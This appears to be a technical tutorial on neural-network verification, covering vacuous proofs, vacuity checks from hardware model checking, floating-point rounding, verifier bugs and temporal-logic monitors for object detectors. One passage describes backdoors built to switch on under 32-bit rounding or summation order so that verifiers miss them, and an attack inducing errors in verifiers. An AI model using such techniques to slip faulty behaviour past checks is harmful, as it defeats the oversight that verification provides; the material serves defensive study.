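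Some explanations were odd. One of the five most widely applicable explanations for correctly recognised ships combined boat, wreck and sea with sausage. VGG19, an older classifier, had the least plausible explanations, but Canizales and colleagues suspect that the linear map may be responsible rather than the classifier. Likewise, a strength predicate may fail because the classifier is faulty or only because the map fits poorly.

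## When does a property hold only because its detector never fires?

One of the properties that Mangal and colleagues wrote for their image classifier could never fail, because no image could satisfy its antecedent (the "if" part). An "if ... then" statement is false only where its antecedent is true and its consequent is false, so it holds throughout any input region where the antecedent is never true. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The property "if g fires, then f brakes" holds vacuously when the detector g stays below its threshold on every input in the region, and a proof of it then gives the engineer no information about the controller f.

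### A proof that never reaches the controller

In the toy example, the detector g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) fires at 0.5 or more, and the controller f(x) = ReLU(x1 − 0.2) + ReLU(x2 − 0.2) brakes at 1 or more. Suppose an engineer checks the property only on darker images, with x1 and x2 between 0 and 0.6. Their sum is at most 1.2, so the detector outputs at most 0.2 and never fires. No counterexample exists, so a complete verifier correctly reports the property as proved. Yet the controller outputs at most 0.8 in this region, so it never brakes. The verifier would also prove the property for a controller that outputs 0 on every image, and it would prove the opposite requirement, that f must not brake when the detector fires.

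The solver also finds no solution to the violation query on the full square, where the controller does brake whenever the detector fires. There, the contradiction depends on the controller's constraints, whereas in the darker region the input bounds and the condition g(x) ≥ 0.5 already contradict each other. A tool that recorded which constraints the solver used could therefore recognise some empty proofs. It would miss others, because a solver may use the controller's constraints even when it doesn't need them.

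A mismatch in units can also keep a detector from firing. Suppose a detector is written for brightness values from 0 to 255, as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 255) with a threshold of 127.5. On that scale, it behaves exactly like the toy detector. But if the query limits inputs to the range from 0 to 1, the detector always outputs 0, so every controller passes.

For a threshold t between 0 and 1, the detector fires on (1 − t)²/2 of the full square, which is 12.5% at t = 0.5 and 0.5% at t = 0.9. An engineer who raises the threshold until the proof succeeds therefore also reduces the number of images the proof covers. Training f and g together, which the reader quoted in appliedAI's summary wondered about, carries the same risk, because keeping g below its threshold removes every violation without changing f.

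### How model checkers find empty proofs

Hardware engineers met this problem long before anyone verified neural networks. They use model checkers, programs that check whether a model of a circuit satisfies a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". A common formula requires that a grant eventually follows every request, and a circuit that never sends a request satisfies it.

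A property that holds only because its detector never fires is a case of antecedent failure. Later researchers cite Beatty and Bryant's *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994) for an early warning that a successful check may not establish the intended requirement. Beer and colleagues, in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking*, developed a formal definition of vacuity and a test for it. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, quote Beer and colleagues' experience that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues report that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

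*Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold in a stronger form. To get a stronger form, the tool replaces part of the formula. If the property still holds whatever the tool puts there, that part has no effect on the result.

Trying every possible replacement would take too long, but one is enough if it makes the property as hard as possible to satisfy. Following Ball and Kupferman, the tool replaces a part with "false" if it stands under an even number of negations and with "true" if the number is odd. The stop-sign property means "g does not fire, or f brakes". The tool replaces "f brakes" with "false" because it stands under no negations, and "g fires" with "true" because it stands under one.

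The table shows the results for three regions of the toy example.

| Property | Both pixels from 0 to 1 | Both from 0 to 0.6 | Both from 0.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: if g fires, f brakes | holds | holds | holds |
| "f brakes" replaced with "false": g never fires | fails at (1, 1) | holds | fails at (1, 1) |
| "g fires" replaced with "true": f always brakes | fails at (0, 0) | fails at (0, 0) | holds |

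Both stronger properties fail only on the full square, so both predicates matter only there. In the darker region, "g never fires" holds, so the original property holds vacuously.

In the brightest region, the detector fires, but the controller brakes whether it fires or not. This is less worrying for safety, because f meets the requirement. The engineer could have proved the simpler statement that f always brakes there, without mentioning the detector. If f brakes on every image in a larger region that includes empty roads, the car is useless even though f satisfies the stop-sign property. To rule that out, the engineer needs another property, such as one that forbids braking on an empty road.

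Beer and colleagues covered a restricted set of properties, which Kupferman and Vardi extended in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. Kupferman and Vardi point out that most model checkers return a counterexample when a property fails but no example when it holds. Beer and colleagues had also proposed generating "interesting witnesses", which are examples that satisfy the property nontrivially. For the toy property, (1, 1) is such a witness because the detector fires and the controller brakes.

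Checking for vacuity adds a modest amount of work. It takes at most roughly the time of one model-checking run multiplied by the length of the formula, a result restated in *LASA* (2025), a paper on using language models to write hardware properties. The stop-sign property contains two predicates, so it needs two extra queries. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that controls AI agents, vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers.

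*Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, reports that according to earlier studies, users don't consider every vacuity a problem. This seems to conflict with Beer and colleagues' experience, possibly because later definitions examine formulas in more detail and so flag more of them. Some vacuous results are also expected. If an engineer divides the full square into smaller regions and proves the stop-sign property on each, the property should hold vacuously on the darker regions, since they contain nothing that the detector ought to recognise. Vacuity becomes a problem if the detector doesn't fire in any of the regions.

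### Formulas that no system can violate

A property can also be empty because of how someone wrote it, regardless of the network. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) asked people to translate requirements for cars into temporal logic. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed goes above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic instead wrote that at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is above 100, then it stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds.

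No car can violate this version. If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the formula holds. If the speed is above 100 throughout, it stays above 100 for the first 20 of those seconds, so the formula also holds. The participant should have written "and" instead of "if ... then".

Dokhanchi and colleagues also ran their checks on 87 formulas from an earlier study of a graphical specification tool. Five formulas were always true or always false, nine of the rest contained a redundant condition, and five of the remaining 73 had a vacuity problem. These checks need only the formula, so an engineer can run them before any network exists. However, they can't show that a detector never fires, because the formula "if g fires, then f brakes" is sensible and only the weights of g determine whether it holds vacuously.

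### A second query for the detector

To check whether the detector can ever fire, the engineer asks the solver for an x in the input region with g(x) ≥ 0.5. This is the violation query without the condition on the controller, so in the VNN-LIB 2.0 file for the toy property, the engineer only has to delete the last assertion, `(assert (< Y[0,0] 1.0))`. Finding no solution is the desired result for the violation query, but here it means that the original property is vacuous. A solution shows that the detector can fire.

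The check is necessary only after the original property has been proved. Any counterexample to that property is an input on which the detector fires and the controller doesn't brake, so it shows that the antecedent can be true.

The engineer can usually remove f from the second query, which makes that query smaller than the original. With only one network left, even a verifier limited to VNN-LIB 1.0 can answer it. But all the constraints on the inputs must stay. Suppose the query limits f's pixels to between 0 and 1 and g's to between 100 and 200, then requires the two images to be equal. No image satisfies these constraints, so the solver can prove any property. If the engineer checked g only on its own range, the solver would find an input that makes g fire, and the engineer would miss the contradiction.

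An incomplete verifier may be able to prove that a property is vacuous but not that it isn't. It computes an upper bound on the detector's output. If the bound is below the threshold, the detector can't fire and the property is vacuous. A bound above the threshold doesn't show that the detector fires, because the bound may be loose, as it was for the generated images of the form (s, 1 − s).

To show that the property isn't vacuous, the engineer therefore needs a concrete input that makes the detector fire. An attack method can often find one faster than a complete solver. Whichever method finds it, the engineer should run the detector on it, because some verifiers have returned false solutions. If the solver runs out of time and no attack succeeds, the engineer still doesn't know whether the proof is vacuous.

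### When the firing input is noise

A single input that makes the detector fire is weak evidence that the property has useful content. The next table shows how the toy detector behaves as the region grows from darker images to the full square.

| Highest value allowed for each pixel | Highest detector output | Share of the region where the detector fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | none |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | one input |
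| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 12.5% |

With a limit of 0.75, the detector fires only at (0.75, 0.75). The property is no longer vacuous, but it constrains the controller on exactly one image.

For real images, the appearance of the input that makes the detector fire also matters. A search for an input that makes a stop-sign detector fire is likely to return noise, as the unfiltered search for counterexamples did in 2022. A detector that misses every real stop sign but fires on some pattern of noise would pass a check that only requires some input to make it fire. The proof would then cover the controller's behaviour only on that noise.

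Running the detector on recorded images gives better evidence and requires no solver. If the detector fires on even one photograph from the region, the property applies to at least one realistic image. The engineer should use many photographs of stop signs, at different distances and in different light, and count how many make the detector fire. If it fires only on large signs in daylight, the proof guarantees something about those images but may guarantee nothing about a sign at dusk.

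The engineer can also centre the input regions on photographs that make the detector fire. The property then can't be vacuous in any of these regions, but the detector may still stop firing after a small change. If each pixel of the toy image (0.8, 0.8) can change by up to 0.1, the detector fires on 87.5% of the region, and the property requires nothing on the rest. With the same range of changes around (0.9, 0.9), the detector fires everywhere. If the engineer can prove that it does, the property reduces to ordinary robustness in that region and no longer needs the detector.

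Random sampling can estimate the share of a region where the detector fires. If the detector fires on none of 1,000 random inputs, the share is below 0.3% with about 95% confidence. For images, this estimate is hard to interpret because nearly all random inputs are noise, and a good stop-sign detector should fire on hardly any of them.

The share also depends on how the engineer describes the region. The toy detector fires on 12.5% of the square. If a generator produces only images with two equal pixels, (s, s), the detector fires whenever s is at least 0.75, which is 25% of the range of s. With a trained generator, the share is the fraction of latent values whose images make the detector fire. This is easier to interpret than a share of all pixel values, as long as the generated images are realistic.

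### Tests that never trigger the detector

Ball and Kupferman apply the same idea to testing, which runs a system on selected inputs instead of proving something about all of them. They call vacuity strong if part of the specification has no effect on any possible run, and weak if it merely had no effect in the tests. The vacuity is strong when a stop-sign detector can't fire anywhere in the region. If the detector can fire but doesn't on any test image, the vacuity is weak. Test results alone can't distinguish these cases, and in the weak case the engineer needs more tests.

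A search for counterexamples can fail in the same way. On the full toy square, only about 125 of 1,000 random inputs make the detector fire and so test the controller. An attack that follows the slope of the violation score can do even worse, because the score is a constant −0.5 wherever x1 + x2 is below 1, which is half the square. An attack that starts there has no slope to follow, so it may report no violation without ever making the detector fire.

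Dokhanchi and colleagues warn that finding no errors in simulations of vehicles or other physical systems gives little reassurance if most of the runs satisfied the requirement vacuously. Their tool checks each run against a second formula, which holds if the antecedent never becomes true. Suppose a system must acknowledge, within 10 seconds, any request made in the first 5 seconds. The second formula then holds if no request occurs in the first 5 seconds. The tool reports such a run as vacuous, even if a request arrives at second 7, because the requirement doesn't cover that request.

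Reporting that runs are vacuous doesn't help a search find non-vacuous ones. *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2017) addresses the search itself for requirements of this form. For the stop-sign property, a search could first raise the detector's output above its threshold and then try to lower the controller's output. In the toy example, the search would still have to start where x1 + x2 is above 1, or use the detector's value before the ReLU, which isn't flat there.

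### Antecedents with several conditions

If an antecedent joins several conditions with "and", checking them one at a time isn't enough. Suppose the toy property should apply only to images that also pass the two-pixel filter from the section on generators, which accepts images whose pixels differ by at most 0.1. Let x1 range from 0 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.6.

The detector fires on (1, 0.6) and the filter admits (0.5, 0.5), so each condition can be true on its own. But the detector fires only if x1 is at least 0.9, and then the pixels differ by at least 0.3. No image in the region satisfies both conditions, so the combined property is vacuous. The second query must therefore contain the whole antecedent.

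A filter alone can also reject every input in a region. If x1 lies between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.5, the pixels always differ by at least 0.3 and every image fails the filter. With a trained autoencoder, this happens whenever the permitted error ε is smaller than the lowest reconstruction error in the region. In the 2022 tests, every counterexample to P2 had passed the filter, even at the strictest setting, so the filter wasn't rejecting everything.

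When conditions are joined with "or", both the second query and the replacement test can miss a detector that never fires. Suppose the property is that the car brakes if there is a red light or a car in front, and the red-light detector never fires while the other detector works. The second query still finds an input, because the car detector alone can make the antecedent true. The replacement test doesn't raise a warning either. Replacing either detector's condition with "true" requires the car to brake on every image, which it doesn't do. Replacing "the car brakes" with "false" requires that neither detector ever fires, but the car detector does. Yet the proof doesn't show whether the car brakes for red lights. The engineer can avoid this by writing separate properties for red lights and cars in front and checking each for vacuity.

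### The traffic-sign proofs of 2022

In their tests, Xie and colleagues proved only the 50 versions of P1 on traffic signs, which require f to output class c whenever g detects c. In the March 2022 preprint, they wrote that they believed the checked networks satisfied P1 because the images had low resolution. In the conference version, they still pointed to the resolution but added that the property was "vacuously true" because g did not detect the class. They offer this as a belief and report no query or test that would confirm it.

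Vacuity seems the most likely explanation. If the detectors could fire, the solver would have proved that 50 pairs of separately trained networks agree on every input that makes the detector fire, including noise. The counterexamples to P1 on digits show that the detectors in those cases could fire. A classifier that outputs class c for every image would also satisfy P1, but this would have had to happen for ten different classes, each time the one being checked. A mistake in the traffic-sign queries could also produce these answers, although the same tool found counterexamples on the digits.

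P1 places no limits on the input, so it is vacuous only if g outputs 0 on every list of 256 numbers. Low resolution could make g miss signs in photographs, but that is only part of an explanation. Training can produce a detector that always outputs 0 if answering "absent" every time already gives a low error. With ten classes of equal size, for example, that answer would be right for 90% of the images.

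Anyone could settle the question with the specification networks that Xie and colleagues put on GitHub. A solver would need one query for each of the 50 detectors to check whether any input makes g output 1. Each query would contain 15 hidden neurons, compared with 51 in the original P1 queries. Running the detectors on the benchmark's test images would be even quicker. If a detector outputs 1 on any image, P1 isn't vacuous for that detector. If it doesn't output 1 on any of them, the question stays open until the solver has searched the remaining inputs.

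## What does a positive answer from the verifier guarantee?

If the detector can fire somewhere in the region, a proof of the stop-sign property isn't vacuous and does restrict the controller. Read literally, it is a theorem about two files:

for every input in the region, if this detector file outputs yes, then this controller file outputs decelerate.

### The missing premise

The engineer wanted to know that the car brakes whenever a real stop sign is in view. To conclude this from the theorem, the engineer must also assume that the detector outputs yes on every camera image that shows a stop sign. No verifier can prove this assumption, because stating it formally would require the formula for "stop sign" that the detector replaces.

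Developers can test the premise, however, and the theorem turns their result into a bound on the controller. On an image inside the region, the controller can fail to brake for a sign only if the detector misses that sign. Therefore

share of signs for which f does not brake ≤ share of signs that g misses + share of sign images outside the region.

Suppose all the images lie inside the region and g fires on each of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs of stop signs. Then g's miss rate is below 0.3% with about 95% confidence, and so is the failure rate of the controller f. Testing f on the same photographs would give the same figure without a proof. The proof is useful when developers retrain f, because they can prove the property again instead of collecting new photographs. A certification body could also test one detector thoroughly on behalf of many manufacturers.

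The bound holds only on average, over photographs like those in the test. If someone puts a sticker on a sign and g fails to detect the sign, the theorem does not constrain f's output.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The theorem itself can also be false for the networks in the car. Most solvers reason over the real numbers, while the car uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a fixed number of digits.

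The toy property shows the effect if the detector's threshold is 0.4. The property then holds over the real numbers, but on some inputs where the detector fires, the controller outputs exactly 1, the minimum for braking. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits. On the image (0.68, 0.68), it rounds the sum 1.36 to 1.4, so the detector outputs 0.4 and fires. The controller adds 0.48 and 0.48, gets 0.96 and doesn't brake. A solver that works with real numbers doesn't report this image as a counterexample, because the detector's exact output is 0.36, which is below the threshold.

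With the original threshold of 0.5, the property still holds under the same rounding. The detector fires only if the exact sum is at least 1.45, in which case the controller's output is at least 1.05 and rounds to 1 or more. An engineer can create such a margin by proving a stricter property, for example that f is at least 1.01 whenever g is at least 0.49. Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep about seven digits, so each rounding error is tiny, but a large network performs millions of operations and the errors can add up.

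Violations of this kind do occur. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Jia and Rinard developed an algorithm that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties that a verifier has proved over the real numbers.

A margin protects against accidental errors but not against a network built to exploit rounding. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. To show the difference, they gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 has too many digits and rounds to 2²⁴. The neuron's output switches on or off a backdoor that makes the classifier give wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and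 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

Other versions react to the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects the result because of rounding. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one of these networks was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten at once.

All ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on order, although the latter never became active in the eight environments they tried. An earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues instead causes numerical errors inside the verifier's optimisation step. It succeeded against three of the eight configurations on which Szász and colleagues could test it.

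They offer no practically sound verifier, and expect that one would have to assume a deterministic environment and follow its exact precision, rounding rules and order of operations. Integer arithmetic would remove part of the problem because the order of additions would no longer matter. However, Cordeiro and colleagues note that integer networks need different encodings from those in mainstream verifiers.

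Rounding matters less directly for the detector because it doesn't have to run in the car. The engineer can define "sign detected" by the detector's exact, real-valued version. But the developers measured the detector's miss rate using rounded arithmetic, so an image close to the threshold may count as detected in their test but not in the proof.

### Permission to use real numbers

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query states which arithmetic it is about. The toy query uses `float32` declarations, so it is about the networks as they run in 32-bit arithmetic, and a solver that works with real numbers doesn't answer it. An engineer who declares the type `real` instead explicitly permits analysis over the real numbers and accepts that the answer may be unsound for the deployed networks.

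Roy and colleagues introduced the `real` type to avoid declaring the many existing solvers that work this way non-compliant. A query can't mix `real` with other types. Declaring the type lets anyone who reads the query see which claim the solver examined, but it doesn't make the proof more reliable.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that even with `float32`, the same ONNX file can compute slightly different functions on two machines, because ONNX doesn't fix the order of operations.

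### Ties and thresholds

The original controller carries out the command with the highest score. If two commands tie, the car's software chooses one, often the first in its list. The VNN-LIB query shown earlier counts a tie as a violation because it uses `>=`. If it used `>` instead, a controller that gives all four commands the same score on every image would pass, even though the car might turn left at every stop sign.

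Rounding can create ties too. If the exact score for "decelerate" is a billionth higher than the score for "accelerate" and both are near 2, the two may be equal in 32-bit arithmetic. A proof that one exact score is higher doesn't rule out such a tie, but a proof that it is higher by a large enough margin can.

The detector's threshold needs the same care. If each toy pixel is at most 0.75, the detector reaches 0.5 on only one image, (0.75, 0.75). For a controller that never brakes, a solver then refutes the property if the condition is `>= 0.5` but proves it if the condition is `> 0.5`.

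### The merged file and the deployed files

When a tool merges f and g, the theorem is about the merged file. Even without merging, several steps separate the trained network from the one that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. The software that runs the network may fuse layers or choose among several algorithms for the same convolution. Merging adds another step, which pads the combined weight matrices with zeros. These zeros make no difference in exact arithmetic, but they make the sums longer, so a library may add the numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result.

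An engineer can run the merged and the original files on the same images and compare the outputs. This would probably reveal a serious mistake, such as swapped inputs, but it covers only those images.

The ACAS Xu test by Alberti and colleagues shows how much a verifier's answer can depend on the form of the file. CAISAR wrote the rescaling into the network file for the version in original units, so each property should get the same answer in both versions. In the table, "holds" means the tool reported a proof, and "fails" means it reported a counterexample.

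| Property | maraboupy, rescaled | maraboupy, original units | PyRAT, rescaled | PyRAT, original units | nnenum, rescaled | nnenum, original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds | timeout | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 2 | holds | timeout | holds | holds | holds | crash |
| 3 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout | holds | holds |
| 4 | holds | fails | holds | timeout | holds | holds |
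| 5 | holds | fails | timeout | timeout | holds | holds |
| 6 | holds | timeout | holds | timeout | holds | crash |
| 7 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout | fails | crash |
| 8 | fails | timeout | timeout | timeout | fails | fails |
| 9 | holds | fails | holds | timeout | holds | holds |
| 10 | fails | fails | holds | timeout | holds | holds |

PyRAT's answers never contradicted each other. It timed out on more properties in original units, but a timeout only leaves a property undecided. The results for maraboupy, the Python version of Marabou, are more worrying. In original units, it reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9 within about five seconds each, although no counterexamples should exist and it had proved all three properties in rescaled form. For property 10, it reported a counterexample even in rescaled form, while Marabou itself proved the property.

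Alberti and colleagues suspect two causes, but neither is confirmed. CAISAR writes its specifications in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit, and maraboupy issued warnings about degraded floating-point precision on property 10. They also found that Marabou and maraboupy support different sets of ONNX operations, and reported this to the developers. The built-in rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because the error on property 10 also occurred without it.

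False counterexamples waste an engineer's time but don't make a verifier unsound. They do show that the solver's calculation of the network's output differs from what the network actually computes, and such a mismatch could also produce a false proof.

### False proofs caused by bugs

A verification method can be sound in theory and still have a faulty implementation. Such faults are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to difficult queries. To test for them, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. During training, each network learned to misclassify certain chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. The benchmark keeps only counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including an attack with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. Because each of the 206 queries has a known counterexample,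 any proof that a verifier reports for one of them is false.

Three established verifiers reported such proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported ten when splitting neurons, all for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small windows of an image with their averages. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which computed wrong bounds without a warning when neighbouring windows overlapped. The developers have since fixed this bug. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs for networks with curved activation functions or a transformer architecture. Its developers suspect the interaction with an external solver, Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

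The average-pooling bug shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. None of the tools reported a false proof on the fully connected networks or on convolutional networks with only ReLUs and no pooling. An engineer should be more cautious if a detector from another supplier contains a type of layer that verifiers rarely handle.

For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These figures include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, and Agate's developer reports a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck isn't on the list, although its developers used an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, to write it over two months. A tool's absence from the list doesn't show that all its proofs are correct,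 because for most queries the organisers can recognise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Some tools also return "unsat", the answer that means "proved", without having a proof. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports "unsat" if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

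Proof certificates would reduce the need to trust a solver. The solver records the steps of its proof, and a much simpler program checks them. Marabou can produce certificates for some networks, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe a checker that uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. A certificate guards against errors in the search for a proof, but not against a wrong query or rounding in the car's computations.

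### Which approximations keep a proof valid

A verifier can over-approximate both networks and still give a valid proof, because each relaxed network allows everything the real one can do. If the relaxed networks have no violation, the real ones have none either. Enlarging the input region or dropping a condition from the query is safe for the same reason. An under-approximation, such as a range computed from samples, can make the proof invalid because it may leave out an input that violates the property.

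Replacing a network with a simpler one is a different step, because the new network gives a single output for each input rather than a range that includes the original output. A simpler detector is safe only if it fires on every input in the region where the original fires. Any violation of the original property then also violates the simplified one, so proving the simplified property also proves the original.

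Suppose the toy controller is faulty and computes ReLU(x1 − 0.3) + ReLU(x2 − 0.3). On the image (1, 0.5), the original detector fires but the controller outputs only 0.9, so the property is false. An engineer then replaces the detector with a simple rule that fires when both pixels are at least 0.8. Wherever the rule fires, the controller outputs at least 1, so the solver reports a proof. That proof doesn't establish the property for the original detector, because the rule doesn't fire on (1, 0.5).

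A rule that fires whenever x1 + x2 ≥ 1 is a safe replacement for the original detector because it can only err by firing too often. Such errors can't produce a false proof, but they can prevent the verifier from proving a property that holds. With this rule, even the correct controller fails, for example on (0.5, 0.5), where the original detector doesn't fire.

The safe direction depends on where the network stands in the formula.

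| Property | Network to replace | Safe replacement |
|---|---|---|
| If g fires, f brakes | Detector g | Fires wherever g fires |
| If g fires, f brakes | Controller f | Brakes only where f brakes |
| If g does not fire, f does not brake | Detector g | Fires only where g fires |
| If the autoencoder h admits an image, f classifies it with confidence | Filter h | Admits every image that h admits |
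| The outputs of f and g differ by at most ε | Reference g | Differs from g by at most η, with ε reduced to ε − η |

The first and third rows allow the simplified detector to differ from g only in opposite directions. One simplified detector can therefore be used to prove both properties only if it agrees with g on every input in the region. Otherwise, each property needs its own simplified detector.

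A compressed detector usually errs in both directions, but a proven bound on its error makes it safe. If its output never differs from the original's by more than 0.05, the engineer can lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45, and the compressed detector will fire wherever the original does. It may also fire where the original outputs as little as 0.4. The correct toy controller still passes, but with no margin, since its output is at least 1 wherever the original detector reaches 0.4. The error bound must hold on the whole region, so it needs its own proof, which the engineer can reuse for every new controller. The affine map that Mangal and colleagues used in place of CLIP's image encoder fits only on average and has no such bound.

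### Rerunning a counterexample

Safe approximations can still produce false counterexamples, such as (0.5, 0.5) for the detector that fires too often. Rounding, merging and bugs can also produce them. Unlike a proof, a counterexample is easy to check. The engineer confirms that the input lies in the region, then runs the original detector and controller on it with the car's own software. The counterexample is real if the detector fires and the controller doesn't brake.

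The input may first need rounding to a value that the camera can deliver. With the toy detector's threshold at 0.3, (0.65, 0.65) is a counterexample, but a camera with 256 brightness levels has no level at 0.65. The violation remains if both values are rounded up to 166/255, but the detector no longer fires if they are rounded down to 165/255.

The competition's organisers changed how they check counterexamples in 2026 for a related reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the query's constraints by up to a small tolerance. This could enlarge the input region and make a true property false, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. The organisers now require the input to satisfy the constraints exactly, and they compute the outputs themselves in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX files. If the outputs fall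 short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof.

If a counterexample fails the rerun, the engineer can't conclude that the property holds. The solver stopped at a false violation and may not have searched the rest of the region, so the engineer has to tighten the approximation or correct the file and run the query again.

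## How are properties over time written when the predicates are object detections?

A monitor evaluates a formula on a sequence of images, either from a recording or while the car is driving, whereas rerunning a counterexample evaluates a property on one image. The monitor's result proves nothing about other drives. Because a monitor needs no solver, engineers can use it with detectors that are far too large for a verifier. They can also write requirements that span several frames, for example that an object detected as a cyclist must not be detected as a pedestrian in the next frame. In this example the detector is both the network being checked and the source of the predicates.

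### Always, eventually, next and until

Suppose a camera records six frames of a car passing a stop sign.

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign in view | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Car brakes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Temporal logic adds operators that look forward from the current frame:

- Next (○) refers to the following frame. "Next, the car brakes" is true at frames 1, 2 and 3.
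- Eventually (◇) means in this frame or a later one. "Eventually, a sign is in view" is true at frames 0 to 3.
- Always (□) means in this frame and all later ones. "Always, no sign is in view" is true at frames 4 and 5.
- Until (U) joins two statements. "p until q" means that q is true now or later, and p is true in every frame before that. "A sign is in view until the car brakes" is true at frames 1 to 4. At frame 4 the sign is already gone, but the car is braking, so nothing more is required.

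The stop-sign property from earlier sections becomes □(sign → brakes), which is false here because the car isn't braking at frame 1. The formula □(sign → ○ brakes), which gives the controller one frame to react, is true. Many temporal logics also allow time limits, such as "eventually within 1.5 seconds".

If this recording stopped at frame 3, the second formula would be false, because there would be no next frame in which the car could brake. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) therefore also uses a "weak next" operator, which is true in the last frame regardless of the formula it is applied to.

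### Why a detector's output needs more than propositions

A statement like "the car brakes" has one truth value per frame. An object detector instead returns a list of detections whose length changes from frame to frame. Each detection usually has a class, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object. A tracker adds an identity number, which should stay the same while the object is visible.

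Reducing this list to propositions such as "a cyclist is in view" makes it impossible to express that a particular cyclist keeps its class, because the proposition stays true if one cyclist vanishes just as another appears. Defining a separate proposition for each object doesn't work either, because nobody knows in advance how many objects a drive will contain.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues illustrate the need for requirements over time with the 2018 Uber accident in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not classify her consistently and so could not predict her path. Testing a classifier one frame at a time does not check how its outputs relate across frames.

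### Objects and stored frames

Dokhanchi, Ben Amor, Deshmukh and Fainekos introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 for requirements about detected objects. A patent on the method, Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, contains this grammar:

φ ::= true | π | x.φ | ∃id@x, φ | x ≤ y + n | ¬φ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ U φ₂

Here π is a predicate about detected objects, such as P(x, id) > 0.7, meaning that object id has a confidence above 0.7 in frame x. The expression x.φ stores the current frame number in the variable x and then evaluates φ. ∃id@x also stores the frame number, and requires that φ be true for at least one object in that frame. Stored frame numbers can be compared, as in y ≤ x + 5. The other operators are defined from these. For example, "for all objects" means that no object violates the statement, and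 "eventually φ" is "true until φ".

Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give an example about cyclists. If the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it must report the same object as a cyclist with a confidence above 0.6 for the next five frames. With C for the class, the formula is

□ ∀id@x, ( C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7 → □ y.( x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5 → C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6 ) )

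The first □ goes through the frames and stores each one as x. The second goes through the frames from x onwards and stores each as y. The formula can then compare the detector's outputs for one object at two different times. Checking it requires no human labels, since it compares these outputs only with each other.

The following detections are invented.

| Frame | Object 1 | Centre of its box, in pixels | Object 2 |
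|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist, 0.65 | (292, 194) | car, 0.90 |
| 1 | cyclist, 0.82 | (300, 200) | car, 0.91 |
| 2 | cyclist, 0.69 | (308, 206) | car, 0.88 |
| 3 | cyclist, 0.66 | (316, 212) | car, 0.90 |
| 4 | pedestrian, 0.64 | (324, 218) | car, 0.92 |
| 5 | cyclist, 0.68 | (332, 224) | not detected |
| 6 | cyclist, 0.69 | (340, 230) | not detected |
| 7 | cyclist, 0.74 | (348, 236) | not detected |

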